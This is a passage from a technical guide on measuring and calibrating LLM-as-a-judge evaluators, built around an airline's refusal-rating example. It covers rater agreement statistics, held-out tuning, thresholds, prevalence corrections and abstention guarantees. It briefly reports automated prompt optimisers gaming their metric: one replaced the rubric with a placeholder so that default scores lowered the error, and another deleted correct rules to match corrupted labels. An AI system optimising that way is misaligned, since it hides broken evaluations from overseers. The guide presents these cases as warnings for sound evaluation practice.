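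The packets need checking too. An audit of Im's packets found that some tool results had been cut short, so Im fixed the fault and regenerated all the packets before the labelling.

Im had planned the clarification meeting in advance and did not repeat the round to reach a target level of agreement. If a team keeps holding meetings, the two raters can learn each other's habits. Their agreement will then rise, but a newcomer with the same guide might still disagree with both.

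Raters can also add rules during the final discussion. Im's raters had to decide how to rate episodes in which a customer confirmed a change and then left before the agent made it. They decided that the agent should still have made the change, and applied that rule to all seven such episodes. Any rule the airline's raters add should also go into the judge's prompt, so that the judge and the raters apply the same standards.

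Some teams replace discussion with a fixed rule. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses the lower of two people's scores, so an explanation gets a high score only if both people gave it one. This saves time, but it makes the reference set stricter than either rater. If two raters each wrongly fail 10% of clear refusals, and their errors are independent, the rule fails 19% of them.

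The airline should also keep human labels separate from labels that a model produced. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a code-quality benchmark in which senior engineers scored 15 code directories and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that agreeing with most of this benchmark means agreeing with another model. Human labels can also be corrupted after they are collected. In one of Wahi's systems, the software that loaded reviewers' decisions reversed some of them, and an automatic optimiser deleted correct compliance rules to match a corrupted label.

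### Measuring how far the raters agree

Two raters who both pass nearly everything will agree often, even if neither reads the messages. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. If one rater passes 80% of refusals and the other passes 70%, pₑ is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. A kappa of 1 means the raters always agree, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict.

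In the second round of Im's policy ratings, raw agreement was 0.742 and kappa was only 0.306. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

pₑ = (0.742 − 0.306) / (1 − 0.306) ≈ 0.63

Both raters called most episodes compliant, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was 11 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 37. In the first round, chance agreement was about 49%, and their agreement was 16 points above it, out of a possible 51.

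Kappa can therefore be low even when raters disagree on few cases. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports the same effect among three LLM evaluators of medical answers. In one category, the evaluators agreed on a high percentage of cases but had a low kappa because the labels were very unbalanced.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. The idea is that raters guess only on some cases, and that lopsided ratings indicate little guessing. Chance agreement under AC1 is at most 0.5 and falls as the ratings become more lopsided, whereas under kappa it rises. For Im's second round, AC1 was 0.595, which implies chance agreement of about 0.36.

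But AC1 can make a judge look far more reliable than it is. Suppose people pass 80% of refusals and a judge passes all of them. Raw agreement is 0.80, and kappa is zero, which is appropriate because the judge caught none of the refusals that people failed. Under AC1, π is 0.9, chance agreement is 0.18, and the judge scores (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.76.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters and missing ratings, and on a rating scale it can count 1 versus 5 as a larger disagreement than 4 versus 5. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.759 for three people who each rated 100 pieces of generated text. With two raters and a yes-or-no question, alpha is usually close to kappa. It would be about 0.29 for Im's second round.

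The airline should report raw agreement and kappa, along with the full table of pass and fail verdicts from the judge and the human raters. The table shows whether a low kappa comes from real disagreement or from a sample with few failures, which no single number can show.

### When both answers are reasonable

Some disagreements between raters are slips that discussion will settle, but others remain after both have read carefully. Suppose the agent writes, "Economy tickets without insurance can't be cancelled after 24 hours." One rater fails this on the false-belief question, because the passenger could still cancel if the airline cancelled the flight. The other passes it, because no ordinary passenger would take the sentence to cover that case.

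Even a single rater may consider both answers to a question reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when the rater lacks context or when the question doesn't fully define the property being rated, so adding raters won't necessarily produce one correct label.

The airline's simplest remedy is to ask separately whether all the statements are literally true under the policy and whether the passenger would make a wrong decision by trusting them. The two raters might then agree that the sentence fails the literal question but passes the practical one.

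If splitting doesn't help, the airline can store all the ratings instead of only the majority label. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. The judge's agreement with the majority label depended heavily on how many people had chosen it. On the unanimous turns, agreement was 0.93 when the judge gave yes-or-no answers and 0.63 when it used a rating scale. The majority label alone doesn't show whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0, but a judge that disagrees with a 3–2 majority is much less clearly wrong. Dropping the split votes isn't a good solution, because the judge would then be tested mainly on easy cases.

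The third option is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. Forcing raters to pick one answer loses information. If half of them pass a refusal and half fail it, half may think only PASS is defensible and half only FAIL, or all of them may accept either answer and have picked one at random. The forced choices are the same in both cases, but in the second, either verdict from the judge would be reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if raters have instructions for what to do when several answers fit.

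People and judges may also settle such cases differently. If human raters give the agent the benefit of the doubt and the judge doesn't, a forced choice makes the judge look too strict, even if both would have accepted either answer. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

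In Guerdan and colleagues' example of toxic comments, Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small second from last on forced choices, but Mistral Small ranked first on response sets. The dataset contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often someone who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they varied this share, Mistral Small's decisions were closer to people's at 30% or more, and Claude Sonnet 3.5's were closer at 20% or less. This dependence on an assumed share is a good reason to collect response sets directly, though it also makes the size of the reported gap less certain.

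To do this, the airline only needs to add a fourth answer, EITHER, and tell raters to use it when both PASS and FAIL are reasonable. EITHER should be separate from INDETERMINATE, which means that evidence is missing, and the judge needs the same option for a fair comparison. The airline can then decide how to treat EITHER. It might count it as a failure for false beliefs, which can cost a passenger money, and as a pass for clarity. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per case on a fully specified question was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per case on an underspecified one.

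Some questions may need to be dropped because agreement on them is low. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* dropped its judged score for the soundness of test plans as an official metric for this reason and kept it only for qualitative analysis.

### What agreement with one person can show

If two raters are each right on 90% of refusals and make their mistakes independently, they will agree with each other 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A perfect judge would agree with each rater 90% of the time, so comparing it with only one rater would make it look wrong on one refusal in ten.

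The rate at which people agree with each other therefore doesn't limit how accurate the judge can be. If the judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, it is about as accurate as one of them, provided the errors are independent. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in AI models, the judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, and pairs of raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Under the same assumptions, each rater would be right about 94% of the time and the judge about 92%. If polite prose misleads both the raters and the judge, however, they will agree more often without being more accurate.

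A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on who the rater is. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that a judge's kappa with each of five experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one annotator on 80.4% of claims and with another on 90.1%. The annotators labelled different claims, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to the annotators and how much to the claims.

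The judge may be more consistent than its human raters, and the mismatches may come from noise in their ratings, but this needs to be tested. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 responses, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Noise in the human ratings is therefore unlikely to explain much of their disagreement with the study's two judges. Few teams will get such high agreement on courtesy or clarity, so the airline needs a test that works with noisier ratings.

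Comparing average kappas isn't enough, because a judge can agree with an expert about as well as two experts agree with each other and still often miss the answers the experts share. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the judge and an expert had a kappa of 0.52 on a question with four possible answers, and two experts had a kappa of 0.54. The paper takes this as a sign that much of the difficulty lies in the question. But when both experts chose the same answer, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time, even though the experts could evidently settle many of those cases. When the researchers merged the four answers into two (whether the model kept its claim or dropped it), the judge matched the experts' shared answer 85.2% of the time.

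*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a more direct test for teams with at least three raters. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge or that rater agrees more closely with the rest. The test gives the judge an allowance, ε, because a judge costs less than a person. If the judge beats enough raters, the team can justify using it in place of a human rater. In three of the paper's datasets, the judge never passed, however many cases people had rated.

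A team with two raters can give a third person the cases where the judge disagreed with both of them, without revealing which answer is the judge's. If the third person rarely sides with the judge, most of those mismatches are probably the judge's errors. Frequent agreement with the judge suggests that the raters were wrong in some of them.

### How many refusals to rate

The precision of a false-pass rate depends on the number of refusals that people failed, not on the total number rated. For a measured rate p and n failures, an approximate 95% interval is

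p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

This formula doesn't work when the judge makes no errors, so the rows with zero false passes use an exact binomial calculation:

| Refusals people failed | Judge passed | False-pass rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 25% | 12% to 38% |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 19% to 31% |
| 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 2% |

Forty failures are enough to identify a terrible judge, but not to distinguish one that misses an eighth of failures from one that misses a third. With 200 failures, the interval would be a little less than half as wide. If 20% of refusals fail, the airline would need to rate about 1,000 at random to find 200 failures. If 5% fail, it would need to rate about 4,000, so oversampling is worth the effort.

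*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* calls for smaller samples because it tests only whether the judge can stand in for a person. It sets a minimum of 30 cases. With ε at 0.2, judges usually began to pass before 100 cases, and at a stricter 0.1 they typically needed 100 to 150. A sample of 100 refusals with a 20% failure rate would contain only 20 failures, so a measured false-pass rate of 25% would have an interval of roughly 6% to 44%.

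These intervals assume that the cases are independent and equally weighted. Im had 24 episodes for each task, so the intervals in that study come from resampling whole tasks instead of single episodes. The airline could have a similar problem if its agent reuses stock sentences. If 150 of its 200 failures contain the same misleading sentence, the measured rate will largely depend on how the judge responds to that sentence, and the uncertainty will be much larger than the table shows.

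## Calibrating a judge against the ratings

The airline can use its human ratings to improve the judge's prompt, set the threshold score for a "fail" verdict, and correct the monthly failure rate it reports from the verdicts. A better prompt makes individual verdicts more accurate. A lower threshold catches more bad refusals but also fails more good ones. The correction changes only the reported rate and leaves wrong verdicts on individual refusals in place.

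### Keeping some ratings back

If the airline tries ten prompts on the same refusals and keeps the best one, part of that prompt's lead over the others is luck on those refusals. The airline should therefore split the reference set before it starts, tune the prompt on one part, and save the other for the final measurement. Both parts need the same mix of passes and failures, and any example that goes into the prompt must come from the tuning part.

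A judge's agreement with humans on its tuning set can overstate its reliability. Wahi describes a judge that scored code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 code directories, it matched the human score on 80% of them, but the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the scores on the full set of 54. If the full set includes the 15, the judge matched 12 of those and only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because only 15 of the 54 directories had human labels and a model had labelled the rest.

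A held-out set can also be too small to show much. On Wahi's largest suite, which tested an agent's prompt, automatic tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. The held-out gain amounts to only two cases, so its similarity to the training gain is weak evidence.

Suppose the airline has rated 400 refusals and split them in half, with 40 failures in each half. The held-out half is the 200 from the invented example at the start. The judge correctly failed 30 of the 40 bad refusals (a false-pass rate of 25%) and wrongly failed 16 of the 160 good ones (a false-fail rate of 10%).

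### Improving the prompt

The obvious way to improve a prompt is to read the cases where the judge and the people disagree, then rewrite the instructions. Wahi did this for the code-quality judge over six rounds. The table shows the reported percentages as numbers of directories. Mean error is the average distance, in points, from the reference score.

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Mean error |
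|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in back-end code | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for subscription leaks in front-end code | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting made no progress. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and only reversed the order of the output, so that the judge had to write its reasons before its score. When the score comes first, it can't draw on reasons the model hasn't written yet, and the model then tends to write reasons that fit the score.

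One of Wahi's examples suggests why better instructions didn't help. A code library contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. It had found the relevant code but misjudged it, so telling it to look more carefully probably wouldn't have helped.

Wahi concludes that constraining a judge's output works better than giving it more advice. The evidence for this is thin. The last prompt matched five more directories than the one before it, but only three more than the original. Each prompt ran once, all the models came from one family, and for 39 of the 54 directories a "match" means agreement with another model. The lower mean error does support the conclusion, and asking for the reason first takes no extra effort, so the airline should ask for it first. A judge that already reasons at length before answering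 may gain less.

An early prototype of the same project shows how tuning can favour a broken judge. An optimiser, a program that rewrites the prompt and keeps the best-performing version, replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose with no scores, and the software that read its answers filled in a 3 for each missing score. The human scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The optimiser therefore chose the prompt with no rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

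The airline can guard against this by counting unreadable answers as missing and by comparing every prompt with a judge that always gives the same answer. It should also choose prompts by their false-pass and false-fail rates rather than overall agreement, because a judge that passes everything reaches 80% agreement.

### Choosing the score at which the judge says "fail"

The airline can ask the judge to score each refusal from 0 to 100 for how likely a person would be to fail it, instead of asking for a verdict. The airline then has to decide which scores count as a failure. Suppose the tuning half gives the results below. The last two columns apply the error rates to 1,000 live refusals, on the rough assumption that one in ten is bad.

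| Fail at a score of | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Bad refusals missed per 1,000 | Good refusals failed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 10% | 25% | 10 | 225 |
| 50 or more | 22.5% | 8.8% | 23 | 79 |
| 70 or more | 50% | 1.9% | 50 | 17 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 catches about 27 more bad refusals and fails about 62 more good ones. That is worthwhile if missing a bad refusal does more than about twice as much harm as wrongly failing a good one. Lowering it further to 30 catches only 12 or 13 more bad refusals and fails about 146 more good ones, so it makes sense only if a miss does about 12 times as much harm.

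The answer therefore depends on what the airline does with a failure. It may also differ between the two questions, because a false belief can harm a passenger more than an unclear explanation can.

Suppose the airline chooses a threshold of 50. On the held-out half, the false-pass rate is 25% and the false-fail rate is 10%, slightly worse than on the tuning half. The difference is three refusals and could easily be chance, but the airline should report the held-out rates because it chose the threshold to suit the tuning half.

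### From the judge's failure rate to the real one

The airline now runs the judge on 1,000 live refusals, and it fails 17% of them. This figure mixes bad refusals that the judge caught with good ones that it wrongly failed. If θ is the real failure rate, a is the false-pass rate and b is the false-fail rate, the share f that the judge fails is

f = (1 − a)θ + b(1 − θ)

The first term counts the bad refusals it catches and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

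θ = (f − b) / (1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. For the airline it gives

θ = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) ≈ 10.8%

We can check this by counting. Of 1,000 live refusals, about 108 are bad, and the judge fails 81 of them. It also fails 89 of the 892 good ones, so it fails 170 in total.

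By the same count, only 81 of the 170 "fail" verdicts are right (48%), compared with 30 of 46 on the held-out half (65%). The judge is no less accurate, but good refusals outnumber bad ones by about eight to one in live use and only four to one in the reference set, so the same false-fail rate produces more false alarms for each bad refusal caught. An airline that told its reviewers to expect 65% of flagged refusals to be bad would overstate the share.

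The raw rate also understates any change in the real failure rate. If the real rate fell from 20% to 10%, the judge's rate would fall only from 23% to 16.5%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out when 28.6% of refusals are bad (b / (a + b)). The raw rate is too high when the real rate is below that point and too low when it is above.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 10.8% depends on three estimates, and each could be off by chance. With n live refusals, and with m₁ bad and m₀ good refusals in the reference set, the standard error is approximately

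√[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (1 − a − b)

For the airline this is 3.9 points, giving a 95% interval from about 3% to 18%. A version that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples gives 2.5% to 18%. The real rate is probably below 20%, but the airline can't tell whether it is nearer 5% or 15%.

About 70% of the variance comes from the false-fail rate. Running the judge on unlimited live refusals would only narrow the margin from ±7.6 points to ±6.8. When failures are rare, the airline needs many rated good refusals to estimate the number of failures precisely, though it also needs rated bad ones to measure the false-pass rate. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the ratings, the airline would want about one bad refusal for every three good ones. Its split of 40 bad and 160 good is not far from that.

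The best threshold for finding bad refusals may not be the best for counting them. With the tuning-half rates from the table, a threshold of 70 misses half of the bad refusals, but it would give a slightly narrower margin than 50 (about ±6 points against ±7) because it produces so few false alarms that there is less to correct.

The airline may not need the judge for this job. If people rated 200 randomly chosen live refusals and ignored the judge, a failure rate of 10.8% would have a margin of ±4.3 points, compared with ±7.6 using the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than using the same ratings directly. With many ratings and unlimited judged cases, a judge that is right on 90% of both good and bad cases does better only if the real failure rate is between 17% and 83%. For a judge that is right on 95% of both, the range is 6% to 94%.

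None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, was accurate enough to beat human ratings alone. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on how hard the judging is as well as on the model.

The advantage of using a judge is that the airline can reuse the same 200 ratings to correct the rate in later months, but only as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

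### When the correction goes wrong

The correction's denominator, 1 − a − b, is called Youden's J and measures how well the judge separates good refusals from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that fails both equally often. The airline's judge has a J of 0.65. Im's small judge, with a false-pass rate of 92% and a false-fail rate of 3%, has a J of about 0.05. Dividing by 0.05 turns an error of one percentage point in the observed rate into an error of 20 points in the corrected rate, so no correction can make that judge's results usable.

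The formula can also give impossible answers, such as a corrected rate of −3% if the airline's judge failed only 8% of live refusals. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports zero in such cases. Its judge decided whether pairs of reviewers' comments were similar and had a false-positive rate of 3 in 94, so any observed rate below 3.2% became zero. A corrected rate of zero doesn't mean there are no failures, since the upper limit in the airline's case would still be about 4%.

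That work computed its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, because comments on the same paper resemble one another, just as refusals that share stock sentences do.

The most dangerous problem is that a judge's error rates may differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower. The Rogan-Gladen correction, using one set of error rates for both models, increased that apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the correction enlarged the error this difference caused.

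Much smaller differences could mislead the airline. Suppose 8% of a new agent's refusals are bad, compared with 10.8% of the old one's, but the new agent's unfamiliar style makes the judge fail 16% of its good refusals instead of 10%. The judge would fail 20.7% of the new agent's refusals. Correcting that figure with the judge's old error rates gives an estimate of 16.5% bad refusals, so the new agent would look clearly worse than the old one.

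Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each agent and checking whether the difference could be zero. This check would have caught the problem in the biology comparison but not in the airline one. The new airline agent's J would be 0.59 against 0.65, and with 200 ratings for each agent the margin on the difference is about ±0.20. Fiedler's mathematics results show the same weakness in the check. The difference in J could have been zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

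The interval around a corrected rate covers only sampling error, not any change in the judge's error rates since they were measured. Fiedler asks evaluators to say whether a result is raw or corrected, and to report the correction method, the judge's error rates, and whether they measured those rates separately for each model. The airline might write: "The judge failed 17% of 1,000 refusals in May. We estimate that 10.8% were bad (95% interval 2.5% to 18%), using error rates from 200 refusals by the same agent, rated in March."

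### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects for the average gap between the judge's verdicts and people's, without estimating the two error rates separately. In the held-out half, the judge failed 23% of cases and people failed 20%, so the judge's rate was 3 points too high. Subtracting 3 points from the judge's live failure rate of 17% gives a corrected rate of 14%.

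A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human ratings and lets the judge adjust them:

θ = y + λ(f − g)

Here y is the share of rated refusals that people failed, g is the share of the same refusals that the judge failed, and f is the judge's live rate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the people's. At λ = 1 the formula is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at λ = 0 the estimate is just y. For the airline, the λ that minimises the variance is about 0.49, so the estimate is 20 + 0.49 × (17 − 23), or about 17.1%.

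| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw rate | 17.0% | ±2.3 | The judge's two kinds of error cancel out |
| Rogan-Gladen | 10.8% | ±7.6 | The false-pass and false-fail rates are the same in live use |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.0% | ±5.5 | The average gap between judge and people is the same in live use |
| PPI++ | 17.1% | ±4.6 | The rated refusals are a random sample of the live ones |
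| Human ratings alone | 20.0% | ±5.5 | The failure rate is the same in live use |

These estimates differ so much because the judge failed 23% of the rated refusals but only 17% of the live ones. If the airline chose the rated refusals at random from the same month, the difference is due to chance, and one this large would occur about one time in twenty. In that case, PPI++ is the best choice. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that under random sampling, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no verdicts.

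If the ratings come from an earlier month when the agent was worse, the 3-point gap is out of date. With fewer bad refusals, the judge has fewer chances to pass one wrongly and more chances to fail a good one, so it overstates the failure rate by more. At a real rate of 10.8%, the gap is about 6 points. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by simulating a change in the failure rate while keeping the judge's error rates fixed. Prediction-powered inference became biased, but Rogan-Gladen did not.

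Oversampling suspicious refusals can make both methods inaccurate, because it can change the error rates as well as the failure rate. In the earlier example of passengers who asked again, weighting the refusals raised the judge's estimated false-pass rate from 24% to 42%. The airline must apply those weights before using any of these formulas.

PPI++ works better than Rogan-Gladen when the judge is poor. As J approaches zero, the best λ does too, so the PPI++ estimate relies increasingly on the human ratings, while the Rogan-Gladen margin grows without limit. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate ratings for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

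For a routine monthly figure, the airline would do best to rate a fresh random sample and use PPI++. Rogan-Gladen is more useful for months without new ratings, if the agent and judge have stayed the same.

### How far to trust the judge's confidence

A judge's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the judge is right, so that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this in *Trust or Escalate* on pairs of answers with known human preferences. They compared two measures of confidence: the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer and the confidence it stated when asked.

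Both measures were much too high. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72% of the time, and each measure was off by about 22 points on average. For Mistral 7B, a small model, stated confidence was off by 41 points. These are old models, but newer judges have also given wrong verdicts with high confidence. In Mohammadi's study, a judge gave a confidence of 0.92 when it passed a reply with an invented cancellation.

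Jung and colleagues ran the judge five times, each time with a prompt showing how a different human annotator had rated five cases, and averaged the probabilities. This method, which they call *simulated annotators*, cut GPT-4-turbo's average error on the same dataset from 22 points to under 10. When they assigned the example ratings at random, the error still fell to about 11 points, so imitating particular people accounts for little of the gain. Most of it seems to come from varying the prompt, which the airline can do without knowing how each of its raters thinks.

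The airline can also keep the judge's scores and use the ratings to convert them into risks of failure. If raters failed 12 of the 20 tuning refusals that the judge scored between 70 and 80, a score in that range means a risk of about 60%. Like the share of correct "fail" verdicts, this conversion depends on the failure rate, so the airline has to recompute it if live refusals fail much more or less often than the rated ones.

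### Letting the judge abstain, with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues also use confidence to decide when the judge should give no verdict. The user chooses a target, for example that the judge must agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it answers. The procedure then works through possible confidence thresholds:

1. Start with a very high threshold, so that the judge answers only its most confident cases.
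2. Count how often it disagrees with people on the rated cases above the threshold.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the real disagreement rate, allowing for the small sample.
4. If the limit is below 10%, lower the threshold a little and repeat. Otherwise, keep the last threshold that passed.

With an upper limit that holds with 90% probability, a threshold with 100 rated cases above it passes if the judge disagrees with the raters on five of them and fails if it disagrees on six. Allowing for the sample size makes a large difference. In 1,000 random trials with 500 rated summaries and a 90% target, GPT-4-turbo met the target only 47.5% of the time when the researchers used the measured disagreement rate instead of the upper limit. When they used the limit with a sequence of three models that passed uncertain cases to the next, the target was met in 90.8% of trials. The judges answered 55.7%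 of cases, compared with 57.7% without the limit.

The guarantee applies only if new cases come from the same population as the rated ones. It also covers overall agreement, which is a poor target for the airline. If 10.8% of refusals are bad, a judge that confidently passes every refusal agrees with people 89% of the time and would meet an 85% target.

The airline should instead limit the share of bad refusals among those that the judge confidently passes. At the threshold of 50, the judge passes 830 of every 1,000 refusals, and about 27 of those 830 (3.3%) are bad, so a useful limit would have to be below 3.3%. To show with 90% probability that the share is below 3%, the airline would need at least 76 rated passes with no errors.

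Conformal prediction instead guarantees how often a range around the judge's score will contain the human rating. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) describes work that applies it to LLM judges. Suppose a person and the judge have each scored 99 refusals from 0 to 5. The airline sorts the 99 gaps between their scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 1.5 points. If the judge then gives a new refusal a 3, the range is 1.5 to 4.5. Ranges built this way contain the human score at least 90% of the time.

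With yes-or-no ratings, the method returns PASS, FAIL or both, where "both" amounts to abstaining. The 90% is an average over all refusals, so the ranges could be right nearly always for clear explanations and much less often for misleading ones. The guarantee holds even with a poor judge, but the ranges become too wide to be useful.

### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

Feuer and colleagues' method, published in March 2026, needs no human ratings. It limits how much a judge's scores can change when someone alters a detail that shouldn't matter, such as an answer's formatting.

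The method first measures the judge's sensitivity Δ, the typical change in its scores when one item in the batch changes in this way. (Technically, it is the root-mean-square change over many such edits.) It then pulls all the scores towards a central value, which reduces their differences, and adds a small amount of random noise. If M(D) is the resulting list of scores for a batch D, and M(D′) is the list after a random irrelevant edit, the guarantee is

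Pr[ ‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ ] ≤ δ

The chance that the edit moves the scores by more than a tolerance τ is at most δ. This requires τ to be greater than Δ√(2/δ), where Δ is the sensitivity, or typical change in the scores. With δ at 1%, τ must be more than 14 times Δ. A tolerance of 0.5 then requires Δ to be less than about 0.035, so the scores usually need shrinking first.

The noise contributes nothing to this guarantee. The theorem sets only a maximum for the noise, and adding independent noise to two lists of scores can only make them differ more. The limit holds because the judge wasn't very sensitive to begin with or because the shrinking has made it less so. Shrinking also makes the tolerance easier to meet without improving the judge. If every score became a 3, no edit could change the scores, but they would contain no information about the refusals.

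Feuer and colleagues therefore check how much information survives the adjustment. With four judges on 500 difficult chat questions, the adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. Because those rankings came from the same biased judges, the correlation shows how well the method preserved the judges' verdicts, but not whether the verdicts were right. Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy.

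The guarantee also applies only to the batch the judge scored and the kinds of edit the researchers tested. It covers an unknown bias only if the effect of that bias is no larger than the effects they measured. A judge that passes every polite but misleading refusal, whatever the formatting, could satisfy the guarantee completely. For the airline, the most useful part is the sensitivity measurement, which quantifies the results of the earlier tests with irrelevant edits.

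### When to calibrate again

What the airline has to redo depends on what has changed, and it can often keep the expensive part.

| Change | What the airline can keep | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, settings or prompt wording | The human ratings | Run the new judge on the rated refusals, then reset the threshold and measure the error rates |
| The agent's model or prompt | The judge's settings, for now | Rate a sample of the new agent's refusals |
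| The cancellation policy or the rating guide | The stored refusals | Rate again every refusal that the change could affect |
| A new language or a new kind of request | The calibration for existing refusals | Rate the new kind separately |
| The share of bad refusals, and nothing else | The false-pass and false-fail rates | Revisit the threshold and the meaning of each score, and draw a new sample for prediction-powered inference |

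Replacing the judge takes little work because the human ratings don't depend on it. Replacing the agent takes more work, as Fiedler's biology comparison shows, because the judge's old error rates may not hold for the new agent's writing.

The airline also can't assume that the error rates it measured for clarity apply to false beliefs. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had a kappa of 0.77 on RewardBench but only 0.28 on JudgeBench. Its rank moved more between benchmarks than any other judge's.

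The weekly run on a fixed set of refusals will reveal an unannounced change in the judge, but not in the agent or its passengers. To detect those, the airline can have people rate a few dozen randomly chosen refusals each month and add the results to the running totals.

The live failure rate can also show that the calibration no longer applies. The judge wrongly failed 16 of 160 good refusals, so its false-fail rate is probably between 5% and 15%. Even if every live refusal were good, the judge should fail at least about 5% of them. If it fails only 3%, either the judge has changed or the live refusals no longer resemble the rated ones.

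The held-out ratings also become tuning data once the airline uses them to choose between two judges or to decide that a prompt needs more work. The next final measurement then needs refusals that nobody has used before.

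## Whether a judge's verdict should block an action

Once the airline has measured its judge's error rates, it has to decide what to do when the judge returns a "fail" verdict. It can block the message before it reaches the passenger, or send it and act on the verdict later.

Whether a verdict should block an action depends mainly on how much harm the block prevents and how much is lost when it stops an action that was fine. There are five usual objections to blocking. The judge's errors add up over a session. When violations are rare, most "fail" verdicts are wrong. Nobody can reproduce or properly appeal a verdict that varies. Some qualities belong to a whole session and can't be judged from a single step. Judging also takes time. Each objection is true of some judges and some requirements, but none rules out blocking altogether.

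The calculations below use the judge calibrated earlier, which has a false-pass rate of 25% and a false-fail rate of 10%.

### How errors add up over a session

Suppose a session contains n judged actions, all of them fine, and the judge wrongly fails each one with probability b. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ

With a 10% false-fail rate and ten judged actions, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

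| False-fail rate | 1 judged action | 10 judged actions | 100 judged actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
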